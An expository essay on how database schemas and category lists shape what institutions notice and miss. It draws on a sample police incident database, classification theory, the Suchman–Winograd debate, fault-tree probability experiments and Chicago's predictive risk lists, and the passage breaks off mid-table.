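# How the data schema of decision-support software shapes what institutions notice and miss

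## What a data schema is, and why its categories matter

Decision-support software selects, organises or scores information for a person who must decide. Police dispatchers use it to see what has happened before at an address, nurses to check a patient's allergies and last visit, and welfare caseworkers to find out which families other agencies have reported. Intelligence analysts use it to connect names, telephone numbers and meetings. All of them work from records, and somebody decided what kinds of record there would be, often years earlier and for another purpose.

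A data schema is the set of entity types, attributes, identifiers, links and permitted values that a system can store. It is decided before the system holds any data. For example, if a hospital's admission form has no box for next of kin, the clerk may hear about a patient's sister, but the hospital will have no record of her.

It is not obvious how far a data schema shapes what an institution notices. An institution with no way to record something may stop looking for it. But people also talk to each other, write in margins and work around bad forms. Some problems that look like the fault of a schema have other causes, such as a mistyped entry, a weak statistical model, a rule from head office or a tired clerk. Telling these causes apart requires examining each case and defining some terms.

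### A small incident database

Suppose a town's police service keeps its records in four tables.

| Table | What one row stands for | What the row stores |
|---|---|---|
| Person | one human being | person number, name, date of birth |
| Address | one building | address number, street, district |
| Incident | one event that someone reports | incident number, date, type, address number, free-text note |
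| Involvement | one person's part in one incident | incident number, person number, role |

An entity is a kind of thing that gets its own record. Here, the entities are people, addresses and incidents. An attribute is a property the system stores about an entity, such as a date of birth. An identifier is a unique number that shows which records belong to the same entity. Without it, nothing connects "Ana Reyes" in March with "A. Reyes" in June. A link joins one entity to another, and the involvement table consists of links, each with a role.

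A permitted value is an entry that a field accepts. The role field accepts victim, suspect or witness; the type field accepts burglary, theft, assault, criminal damage or other. "Other" is a residual category, meaning one for whatever fits none of the named categories. A required field is a field the officer must fill before the system will save the record. In this town the officer must give a date, a type and an address, but may leave the note empty.

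The default workflow is the order of screens, required steps and preset choices that a user gets unless they change it. For example, a new incident record might open with today's date already filled in, and each sergeant's first screen might list the past thirty days' incidents in their own district, newest first.

People in software often call a schema an ontology when it uses the organisation's own words, such as person, case, vehicle and arrest. The American company Palantir uses the same term for the core of its platforms.

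Now put three incidents into the tables. Joined up for reading, they look like this:

| No. | Date | Type | Address | District | Victim | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | burglary | 14 Mill Lane | North | Ana Reyes | Neighbour saw white van, ladder on roof |
| 2 | 20 April | burglary | 9 Dock Street | South | Joan Pike | Van outside, roof ladder |
| 3 | 2 June | theft | 14 Mill Lane | North | Ana Reyes | |

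To find who has been a victim more than once, the software takes the involvement rows with the role "victim", counts them by person number, and returns Ana Reyes. To find which addresses had a burglary and then a theft, it matches incidents on the address number, compares types and dates, and returns 14 Mill Lane. Users can get answers to both questions even if the designers of the tables never thought of them. The same is true of any question that a user can phrase in terms of the stored entities, attributes and links, which is why institutions put up with the work of filling in fields.

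An analyst cannot write a query to find vehicles that turned up at more than one burglary, because the schema has no vehicle table and therefore no vehicle numbers to count. This is different from running a query that returns "none". The analyst can search the notes for the word "van", which finds both incidents because both officers happened to use it. If one had written "Transit", the search would have missed that incident. The data also cannot show how long victims wait before they call the police, because the incident row has only one date. The row for the June theft does not show whether the thief took a bicycle or a passport, because it records only "theft".

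If a system has no vehicle screen, nothing in it prompts users to wonder about vehicles, whereas an empty search result at least lets them ask why it is empty.

### Four ways of hiding a fact

The following is a working list and not a standard taxonomy from the database literature.

1. The schema has no entity or identifier for the thing. The van is an example. So is a person whom the system fails to hold together: if an officer creates a second person number for Ana Reyes in June, she becomes two women with one incident each.
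2. The entity exists, but the schema has no attribute for the property that matters, such as the date on which a victim called.
3. The category or unit is too coarse. "Theft" covers bicycles and passports, and a count by district can hide a run of burglaries in one street.
4. The default workflow never shows it. The burglaries at Mill Lane and Dock Street lie in different districts and 48 days apart, so no sergeant ever has both on the opening screen. Both are in the tables, and a query that found them would take a minute to write. Nobody has a reason to write it.

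Some of these problems are much easier to fix than others. A programmer can quickly change the opening screen, and the old incidents will appear on it. Adding an attribute is also quick, but it will be blank in every past record. Coarse categories lose information when the record is entered. If the officer picks "theft" and leaves the note empty, no one can later tell from the record that a bicycle was stolen.

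### Classifications and what they leave over

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) gives a fuller account of what categories do inside institutions. It defines a classification system as a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things to do some kind of work. An ideal system sorts by consistent principles, has mutually exclusive categories, and covers everything in its domain. None of the working systems Bowker and Star examined meets these requirements, and they doubt that any could.

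A database can still make categories look mutually exclusive and complete when they aren't. If the type field takes only one value, an incident can't be recorded as both burglary and assault, even when an intruder hits the householder. Ending the list with "other" makes it formally complete, because every incident then fits a category.

Bowker and Star's other main theme is invisibility. People who use a good system stop seeing it, and the arguments behind its categories end up in archives or inside software. Their chief example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list that health authorities worldwide use to code illnesses and causes of death. Its original version had some 200 diseases because that was about as many as would fit on the large census sheets then in use.

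The list's uneven level of detail also has a history. ICD-9-CM, an American version of the ninth revision, has separate codes for falls from playground equipment, a cliff, a chair, a wheelchair, a bed, other furniture and a commode. Someone who falls out of a tree or off a haystack goes under E884.9, "other fall from one level to another", together with people who fall off embankments and stationary vehicles. If a clinic in an orchard district treats a fruit picker who broke a hip falling from a tree, the doctor and the clerk may both know about the tree, but the correct code is still E884.9. At the end of the year, the health department can count falls from commodes but not from trees, and more careful coding would not help. The list's makers drew fine distinctions where some agency was likely to act on them, and those agencies mostly served industrial countries. Redrawing the categories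 makes older statistics harder to compare with new ones.

E884.9 is a residual category. Star (2010) gives everyday examples in *Residual Categories*, such as "none of the above", "not applicable" and "etc.", and notes that things become residual for many different reasons. The makers of the ICD used "not elsewhere classified" throughout the list but never at the top level. Bowker and Star explain that this keeps uncertainty local, so it does not fall on a single disease. A badly described heart death, for example, still counts as a heart death. That seems sensible for mortality statistics, but it probably also makes the cases that don't fit harder to see as a group, since a large "other" at the top of a report at least prompts someone to ask what is in it.

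Before a group at the University of Iowa drew up a list of 336 nursing interventions, medical records had little place for nurses' work. One nurse told Bowker and Star that "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room". The Iowa list gave hospitals a way to record the work, but having a place in a schema does not always benefit the people who get one. Hospitals could also use the list to supervise nurses more closely or to take the simpler tasks away from them.

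Bowker and Star imagine two clerks who enter data into the same medical database. One considers abortion a crime and leaves it out, while the other considers it a routine procedure and records it. A third person who uses the database to compile statistics on how common abortion is cannot tell that the two sets of records are not comparable. Neither clerk has mistyped anything, but the schema let each decide whether to record abortions, and the records do not show what they decided.

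Over time, records can change the thing they describe, which Bowker and Star call convergence. If doctors record only the physical signs of illness and can offer only physical treatments, then schizophrenia can appear only as a chemical imbalance. A similar process in computing is the feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data it later learns from.

This theory draws on archives, interviews and close reading of lists. It gives good reason to think that every schema leaves something out and that the omissions reflect somebody's priorities. It does not measure how often different categories would have changed a decision, and Bowker and Star give many examples of people working around the categories they have.

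### What travels upward

People at the top of an institution seldom see events, and often see counts and summaries instead of records. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958) gave an early account of what happens to information on its way to them. They argue that an organisation's technical vocabulary and classification schemes largely determine what members can easily tell one another. Information moves through the organisation less easily when it does not fit that vocabulary. Over time, members also come to see the world in those terms.

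They also described what they called uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person up cannot easily check the conclusion and so has to trust it. In the town with the four tables, an officer hears a hesitant story from the householder, wonders whether a relative took the jewellery, and picks "burglary". The analyst receives a record of one burglary, and the chief receives a chart showing burglary up by four per cent. The officer's doubt is information, but neither of them receives it, because the type field has no value for "probably" and the chart has no room for notes.

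March and Simon were writing about offices that ran on memos and conversation, where a determined subordinate could always add a paragraph. A required field with six permitted values is stricter than the shared vocabulary of such an office. But unlike most memos, a database also keeps the underlying records, so a chief who distrusts the chart can in principle open the incident and read the note. Whether chiefs do so depends on workflow and habit.

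Bowker and Star borrow the word "satisfice", which means settling for an option that is good enough, to describe how doctors fill in death certificates. A 1927 manual on deaths with several simultaneous causes listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and complete instructions would have run to 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors find the task boring and clinically unimportant. They have favourite categories, which vary by region, and autopsy findings often differ from the code on the form. A finer schema is therefore not necessarily more informative, because past some point people stop using the extra categories or use them carelessly.

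### The quarrel over The Coordinator

In the 1990s two researchers argued in print over whether people should be made to fit their work into such categories at all. The dispute concerned The Coordinator, a mail program that grew out of the work of the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores. Winograd and Flores started from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats utterances as actions, such as requesting or promising. A user of The Coordinator chose the kind of act from a short list of labels, wrote the content in ordinary prose, and entered the message's timing relative to earlier and expected ones. The program kept track of who had asked for what and who had promised it by when. In the terms of the incident database, a message was an entity, its label was an attribute with a few permitted values, and the workflow came from a diagram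 of possible moves in a conversation.

In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) attacked both the theory behind The Coordinator and its purpose. An anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she pointed to studies of recorded conversation in which a speaker's intention takes shape partly through the listener's response, so the sentence alone does not settle it. The Coordinator avoided this difficulty by making speakers label their own intentions, and colleagues and managers could then use the record of those labels to hold one another to account. She concluded that the design carried "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions".

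Suchman took her model of what categories do to people from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied teenagers and their cars. Adults called them teenagers, but they called themselves hotrodders, worked out elaborate typologies of cars and drivers, and enforced these on each other. Sacks treated this as a small revolution because the young people had taken back the power to name themselves. Suchman saw The Coordinator as doing the opposite, since outsiders supplied the names. She also noticed an awkward passage in which Flores, Winograd and their colleagues wrote that the program worked best where users were fairly confident of their own position and power. In her view, that made it a tool for reproducing an existing order.

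Suchman cites field reports which found that users of The Coordinator took up some parts of it and ignored others as it suited them. If so, the labels constrained people less than her charge of discipline implies. Suchman thought that whatever success the program had came from this selective use.

*Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (Winograd, 1994) used the example of Winograd's grandfather's shop to explain why organisations standardise their records. His grandfather took money out of his pocket when he bought something and put money in when he sold something. This worked with an employee or two, but as the business grew he needed written accounts, partly for himself and partly for the tax authorities. A firm with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers cannot let each office invent its own bookkeeping, because nobody could then match one set of books against another.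 Winograd held that requests and promises must likewise be explicit between people who work on different continents, though people who meet every day can leave them vague. He took it as settled that a large organisation needs standard procedures, and thought the argument should be about which ones suit the work.

He added that the computer programs engineers know how to build can only work with fully worked-out typologies, a limit that affects every schema. He denied that his theory was meant as a complete account of conversation, and he thought only a very narrow-minded user would take it for one. He granted Suchman that explicit labels suit some settings better than others; they had been received much better in the management of engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that the people whose work the categories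 describe have to take part in making them, and that it is dangerous to believe that any representation captures all that matters to people in a situation.

*Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, Volume 3, Issue 1 (1995), carried twelve commentaries on the exchange and Suchman's reply, *Speech Acts and Voices*, in which she quotes and answers many of them. Michael Lynch distinguished two claims that the designers had conflated: that the program brought out a structure already implicit in office talk, and that it gave people a structure to which others could hold them. The program might do the second even if the first claim were false. Bill Curtis expected people to judge such systems by performance and not by politics. Suchman replied that somebody has to define good performance, and that doing so is itself a political act. R. H. R. Harper regretted that Suchman had not studied the program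 in use, and she agreed that she had not set out to.

D. W. Randall's objection is the most useful one for tracing a failure to a schema. Suchman had cited missionaries who banned native names and gave people Christian ones. Randall asked whether the new categories or the ban itself cut later generations off from their past. Suchman answered, "Both." That may well be right about the missionaries, but it leaves open how much each contributed. An institution that wants to avoid repeating a failure needs to know whether to change the form or the order issued with it.

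In the same reply, Suchman narrowed her case, writing that she objected to some people imposing categories on others for the others' improvement, not to categories themselves. The questions to ask about any scheme are who defined it, whom it sorts, and what it does for whom. She agreed with Wanda Orlikowski that finding out whom a category system helps and whom it constrains requires empirical study of the categories' content, the setting and the people involved. She called herself "deeply undecided" about how far a tool's design structures its later use.

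By the end of the debate, the two sides were closer than their opening papers suggest. Winograd is surely right that large institutions need shared categories, and Suchman is right that the people who choose them tend to be managers and designers, whose concerns are then treated as everyone's. Neither gave an example of an institution that missed something important because of its categories and would have caught it with different ones.

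### Telling the schema's effect from other causes

To make such a case, one has to put four questions to each failure.

A data schema can hide a fact only if the fact was available to the institution. This means that someone on the staff knew it, it was in the files, or a routine enquiry could have found it. If nobody knew about the van, it was not hidden by the lack of a vehicle table.

A claim that the schema or the workflow excluded or hid information must identify a missing entity or identifier, a missing attribute, a coarse category, or a screen that did not show the information. Saying in general terms that the system is rigid is not enough. An overseer, meaning a person or body responsible for checking or directing an institution or a system, will often find the cause hard to establish from outside, because the system's reports have the same gaps as the system.

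A fair test of whether another design would have revealed a missed fact considers only designs the institution could have run day to day. After any disaster, one can name a field that would have caught the problem, but a design that includes it is not a real alternative if it leaves staff with too much typing. Bowker and Star remark that a form with 20,000 bins is practically unusable for data entry.

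Bad data, policy and plain error often explain a miss too, at least in part. Bowker and Star report that doctors who want to spare a family's feelings may record syphilis as heart failure on the death certificate, or suicide as a stroke. The classification has codes for syphilis and suicide, so these deaths are hidden by false entries rather than by missing categories. In some countries the doctor reports the cause separately and anonymously to the statisticians, which removes the reason to disguise it without changing the categories. Policy can also work through a schema, as when a field is missing because a privacy law forbids it. Plain error includes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

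Bad design can cause bad data. Benetti, Palma and Sanchez Varretti (2026), in *A Categorical Error Sensitivity Index (ISEC)*, study manual data entry in small and medium-sized firms and describe mistakes they call irrecoverable. The wrong entry is a valid category and breaks no database rule, nobody notices it when the totals are added up, and nobody can later work out what the clerk meant. The paper proposes a score for ranking pairs of categories by how easily people will confuse them. The score is higher when the two categories occur often and are similar in meaning and spelling. On this view, the clerk makes the mistake, but whoever put two near-identical codes on one list made it likely. The preset date in the town's incident form can lead to a similar error when an officer enters Monday's burglary on Wednesday and forgets to change the date.

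Suppose the van comes back for a third burglary in July and a newspaper blames the database. Both earlier notes mention a van with a ladder on its roof, but the schema had no vehicle entity. Even a vehicle table would have held only two vague descriptions with no identifier to join them, because neither neighbour took down the registration number. A first screen that listed burglaries from both districts over three months would have taken little work to add, and it would have put both notes in front of the same sergeant, who would still have had to read them.

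## Experiments in which people were shown an incomplete list of causes

The effect of a list of categories is hard to isolate in a working police station, because the list, the training and the caseload tend to change together. An experimenter can give two similar groups the same problem with different lists and compare their answers, which rules out bad data, policy and weak statistical models as explanations for any difference. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, at first with a diagram that engineers call a fault tree.

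A fault tree begins with an unwanted event and sorts its possible causes into branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the example of radioactive waste escaping from a salt deposit. Groundwater could carry the material out, or a large meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcanic eruption could release it directly. Engineers draw these trees for technologies too new to have accident statistics, so somebody has to decide which branches to include, and experts do overlook some. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the systems' electrical cables had not been kept apart.

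### A car that will not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an experiment in which college students received a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start, delaying the driver by at least a minute. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The named branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. The students estimated how many of every 100 such delays came from each branch, with their answers adding up to 100.

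One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Both pruned trees kept the "all other problems" branch, and every group read a warning in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

A car with a dead ignition fails to start whether or not a diagram mentions ignition. So the share that the first group gave to the deleted branches ought to have moved into "all other problems" when the other groups answered. The researchers ran the same test on professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average; 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 a pruned one. Slovic and colleagues reprint the results:

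| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", pruned tree | What the pruned figure should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; no battery, fuel or engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; no starting, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 46.8% in the first row is the sum of what the full-tree students gave to the starting system (19.5), ignition (14.4), mischief (5.1) and "all other problems" (7.8). The figure for "all other problems" should have risen sixfold but did not quite double. The rest of the missing share went to the branches still shown, with the battery rising from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system from 19.3% to 30.9%. Removing the three deleted branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100% gives nearly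 the same figures: 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel and 12.8% for everything else. On average, this group answered much as if starting, ignition and mischief problems did not exist. The students who lost the battery branch allowed somewhat more for unlisted causes, perhaps because a flat battery is the first thing most drivers think of.

Experience probably helped the mechanics, so the researchers' conclusion that they were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students seems a little harsh. The mechanics who saw the deleted branches gave them 38.1 points, so those who did not see them should have added that much to "all other problems". They added 15.5 points, or about 41% of that amount, while students given the same tree added only about 16% of what they should have. The comparison is rough because the two groups of mechanics had 13 and 16 people.

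It did not help enough, though, and lack of knowledge can't be the reason, because someone who has repaired cars for 15 years knows about ignition faults. The mechanics' result therefore meets most of the requirements for a claim about a schema: the information was available, the missing categories can be named, and a diagram with six branches instead of three would have been usable.

A second study repeated the finding. People who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason, listed or not. An incomplete list can therefore make a problem seem less likely overall, as well as change which causes people blame for it.

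### Why the missing share does not move

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability is the tendency to judge a thing common when examples of it are easy to recall. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be about as frequent a cause of death as stroke, though strokes killed about 11 times as many people. On this account, readers of the pruned tree are not reminded of ignition faults, so they leave them out when they estimate "all other problems".

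Ambiguity in the labels could explain part of the rise in the battery's share. A corroded battery cable could reasonably go under the battery or the starting system. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, a reader may count the cable under "battery". That part of the rise would then come from a broader reading of the label rather than a misjudgment about what causes car trouble.

Under the credibility explanation, readers trust that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. This is often a sensible assumption, since a repair manual would normally cover something as important as the ignition system. Readers could still assume this after seeing the warning in the instructions. Someone told that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" might expect a few unusual causes to be missing, but probably not the causes of half of all breakdowns.

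Each explanation suggests a different fix. If people forget causes, the software should prompt them with more. If the labels are ambiguous, they need better definitions. If people trust the list too much, someone should tell them how much it leaves out. To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of a cover story and separately observed which causes participants came up with. If trust were the whole explanation, people given a less believable story should have judged unlisted causes more likely. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* divides the memory explanation further, since people might judge by how easily causes come to mind or by which causes they recall.

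Memory and ambiguous labels can explain very little of the results of some experiments with doctors. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) draws on support theory, which two of the researchers, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposed to explain how people judge probabilities. Under this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description of the same event usually gets a higher probability. For example, people will tend to judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "death from an accident".

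Their first problem resembled the car experiment. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford University. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other doctors' list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69% on the long list. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. The doctors with the short list may not have thought of a kidney infection, so this result fits the memory explanation well enough.

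At Tel Aviv University, 52 experienced physicians read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each judged the chance of one outcome. The average answers were 14% for dying during the admission, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These four outcomes cover every possibility, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Forgetting and ambiguity don't explain the excess, because no doctor forgets that a patient who survives the first year may survive the tenth, and the boundaries between the outcomes are exact. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about, compared with the alternatives the question left unspecified.

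The researchers also tested whether people overrate whatever they are asked to evaluate, regardless of what a list includes. They asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half judged his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and the other half his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. With only two possibilities, naming one more or less names the other, and the excess disappeared. Redelmeier and colleagues grant that the excess may arise partly because a question about an outcome hints that the outcome is plausible. But the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had less reason to take their own question as a hint.

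The effect can therefore occur without forgetting, although forgetting may well make it larger. This gives reason to doubt that well-trained staff will fill the gaps in a form from their own knowledge.

### The pull toward equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, proposed another mechanism, in which people who have to spread probability over a list start by giving every item an equal share. They then adjust the shares toward what they believe about each item, but not far enough. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities were divided up, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

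A weighted average expresses the idea:

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b

Here n is the number of categories on the list, including "other", b is the person's underlying belief about the category, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, on the equal split. Suppose w is 0.4 and a nurse's belief in some diagnosis is 0.10. If the screen lists four categories, her judgement is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16. If it lists eight and she knows the same things about the patient, her judgement is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.11.

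A short list raises estimates for rare problems and lowers them for common ones. With the same weight and four categories, a problem that she believes accounts for 0.70 of cases comes out at 0.52. Splitting a category also raises its total. If the diagnosis with a belief of 0.10 is split into two halves of 0.05, making five categories, each half comes out at 0.11, for a total of 0.22 instead of 0.16. Fischhoff and colleagues had already seen this with cars, where people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. Adding more detail to the branches had only small effects.

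The doctors' answers about the woman with abdominal pain also look much like this. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the three-item list, where an equal share is 33%, and 16% on the six-item list, where an equal share is 17%. The match may be partly luck, since ectopic pregnancy must have averaged about 19% on the three-item list, well below an equal share.

The formula alone does not explain the car experiment. A student who knew nothing about cars and divided 100 evenly among the four branches of a pruned tree would have given 25% to "all other problems". A student who relied entirely on knowledge should have given 46.8% or more. Any mixture of the two would give at least 25%, but the two groups of students gave 14.0% and 22.7%, and the mechanics 21.5%. The full-tree answers may also have been pulled toward equal shares, but those students gave mischief only 5.1%. An equal share among seven branches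 is 14.3%, so the weight on the equal split was at most about 0.36. At that weight, students shown the first pruned tree should still have given "all other problems" about 35%. The pull toward equal shares therefore accounts for at most roughly a third of the shortfall, and something else, such as forgetting or trust in the diagram, must explain the rest.

Fox and Clemen argue the converse, that the older explanations cannot fully account for partition dependence. Both claims can be true. Most likely, people misjudge a short list for several reasons, and the mix of reasons varies with the task.

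Partition dependence also appears when people see no list. The question "How likely is it that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, so the equal share is one half. The question "How likely is it that the hottest day next week will be Sunday?" suggests seven, so the equal share is one seventh. In four studies from 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich found that answers leaned toward whichever share the wording suggested. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* is an independent replication of some of those studies. It is a Registered Report, which means that reviewers assess the plan before the researchers have results. Because it tests the wording of questions, it is not a substitute for a large modern replication of the car experiment. Later research did find the pruning effect again, for example in the first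 experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*.

Economists now build theories on partition dependence. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, calls it a widely reported experimental finding and models a person who has a stable underlying belief but reports a different one. The report is a compromise between staying close to the belief and spreading probability evenly. In this model, a person can give a distorted answer on a form without holding a distorted belief, so a colleague who asked the question another way might get a better answer.

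In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found the same effect when people allocated money to beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over future periods, or chose from a menu. A charity that lists its projects under four headings may therefore get a different division of donations than if it listed them under eight, even if donors' views of the projects are the same.

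### What reduces the effect

The simplest remedy is to unpack the broad category, as the longer list of diagnoses did. In the abdominal pain problem, this raised the probability assigned to the diagnoses missing from the short list by 19 percentage points. Unpacking can also change what people choose to do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Every description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, but half the students saw only sinusitis named, while the other half also saw four more serious diagnoses, such as bleeding around the brain. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of the students who read only about sinusitis and 32% of those who read the longer list.

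Nobody knows which group of students was closer to the right answer, since the patient was fictional and needless scans have drawbacks too. The formula shows how unpacking a category can turn an underestimate into an overestimate. If a list has three named categories and an "other" whose correct probability is 0.40, and w is again 0.4, the formula gives "other" 0.34, which is too low. If "other" is replaced by four named categories with correct probabilities of 0.10 each, they get about 0.12 each, or 0.47 altogether, which is too high. A designer who unpacks one category therefore also decides which things will get more attention. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, which is probably safer than just making the list longer. They add that no simple method eliminates the effect.

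Expertise reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen also found less bias among people who knew the subject, but leading decision analysts, whose job includes asking other people for probability estimates, showed it too. Fox and colleagues found that relevant experience and strong preferences both weakened the effect on choices.

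People could also write down the causes they can think of before they see the official list. If the trouble is memory, this should help, because the user would already have the ignition system in mind. It would do less to reduce the excess in the heart attack problem, where nobody had forgotten anything. Russo and Kolzow had people generate causes to find out what came to mind, so it is also a way to diagnose the problem. The studies of doctors do not estimate how much it would help as a routine step.

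*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a more technical option for analysts who elicit probabilities professionally. It starts from the same kind of weighted sum and aims to reduce partition dependence by subtracting one judgment from another, which removes the equal-split term. Suppose a mechanic believes there is a 0.20 chance that a repair will cost less than $100 and a 0.50 chance that it will cost less than $200. If he is asked about each as a separate yes-or-no question and puts a weight of 0.4 on an even split between yes and no, he answers 0.32 and 0.50. The difference is 0.18, which is 0.6 times the 0.30 he really assigns to a cost between the two amounts. This is still too small, but every such difference shrinks by the same factor, so the analyst can compare them. The method suits a consultant who has an afternoon for one decision,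 but it would be hard to build into a screen that a nurse fills in forty times a shift.

### From a sheet of paper to an institution

The car experiment measures inconsistency between groups, and nobody counted real breakdowns. The 46.8% that the first group of students should have given to "all other problems" comes from other students' estimates. Mechanics attributed 24.8% of failures to ignition, while students attributed 14.4%. The groups that saw pruned trees were also small. The direction of the effect is well supported across several kinds of people and problems, but its size in any particular office is unknown.

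The participants in these experiments also made single judgements on paper, working alone and mostly with nothing at stake. A mechanic can test his estimate by replacing the battery, and if the car still won't start, he can look for another cause. He can also ring the customer, ask a colleague or write a note on the job sheet. Institutions can correct their judgements in all of these ways, but the participants had only one box for all unlisted causes and no way to say what they would put in it.

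Such corrections work best when people discover a mistake quickly, as they do with a car. A welfare agency that overlooks a cause of family breakdown may not find out for years. Asking more people also helps less if they all work from the same list. Averaging many opinions tends to cancel random errors, but every group that saw a pruned tree erred in the same direction. Within institutions, the closest match to these experiments is forms on which people judge a fixed set of options, such as a triage screen or the evidence matrices that some intelligence analysts use. The experiments are weaker evidence about forms that only record what happened, like the town's incident form, because people filling them in don't estimate probabilities.

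## Chicago's risk list, which could not include shooting victims who had never been arrested

Between 2012 and 2019 the Chicago Police Department used six models in turn to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. Police officers read estimates made by software, whereas people in the fault-tree experiments made their own estimates from a list somebody else had drawn up. The first five models produced the Strategic Subject List, and the sixth was the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how the last two models worked and what went wrong with them.

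### How a person got a score

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built all six models, and the department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first model, which predicted only who would die in a homicide. It used two numbers, a person's counts of first-degree and second-degree co-arrest links to homicide victims. Someone who was arrested with a person later killed has a first-degree link to that victim, and anyone else arrested with that someone has a second-degree link. The Institute's researchers added up each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which risk rose faster and faster with the number of links. For people with many links, the curve gave odds of death thousands of times those of the general public. The researchers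 did not trust figures that large and capped them at "500+".

Headquarters was then supposed to send each of the 22 police districts the names of its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. In practice, headquarters staff also added and removed names based on their own intelligence. The list sent out on 26 March 2013 had 426 people on it.

By version 5, the list had grown to hundreds of thousands of people and used eight inputs. Two counted the times a person had been a victim, one for shootings and the other for aggravated battery or assault. Three counted arrests for violence, for weapons and for drugs. The others were gang affiliation, the trend in the person's recent criminal activity, and age at latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher. Scores ran from 0 to 500, according to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a public copy of the data without names.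 Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation and replaced the scores with five tiers. The Chicago Police Department estimated the chance of involvement in a shooting or homicide over 18 months at 27–35% in the top tier and at most 1% in the bottom tier.

The department's information division removed the names from its records and sent the records to the Institute for scoring. When the Institute returned the scores, the division matched them to names. The scores then appeared on a dashboard open to everyone in the department and in a crime-mapping program. From March 2015, officers also wrote an arrestee's score into the text of the arrest report, or noted that the arrestee had none.

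The department used the scores in several ways. In Custom Notifications, police and outreach workers visited people at home, warned them of the danger and the legal consequences of further violence, and offered social services. Another programme selected repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. A general order in force from 2016 to February 2019, which the ACLU of Illinois (2025) has posted as a court exhibit, lists ten criteria for selecting them, including being on the Strategic Subject List and being the "Victim of a Shooting". Being shot could therefore count twice towards a person's selection, both directly and through their score.

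### A speeding driver and a gunshot victim

Everyone arrested at least once in the four years before a calculation got a score, whatever the arrest was for. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. Crime victims with no arrest got no score. The department told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that victims, unlike arrestees, had no unique identifier. Chicago police assign an Individual Record (IR) number to each person they arrest and fingerprint, and it stays the same through every later arrest. Victims give a name and perhaps a date of birth, but no fingerprints.

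The office illustrated this with a person arrested for speeding, which can be a misdemeanour, and a person with a gunshot wound. Suppose that these are Leo and Dana, and that neither has any earlier record:

| | Leo | Dana |
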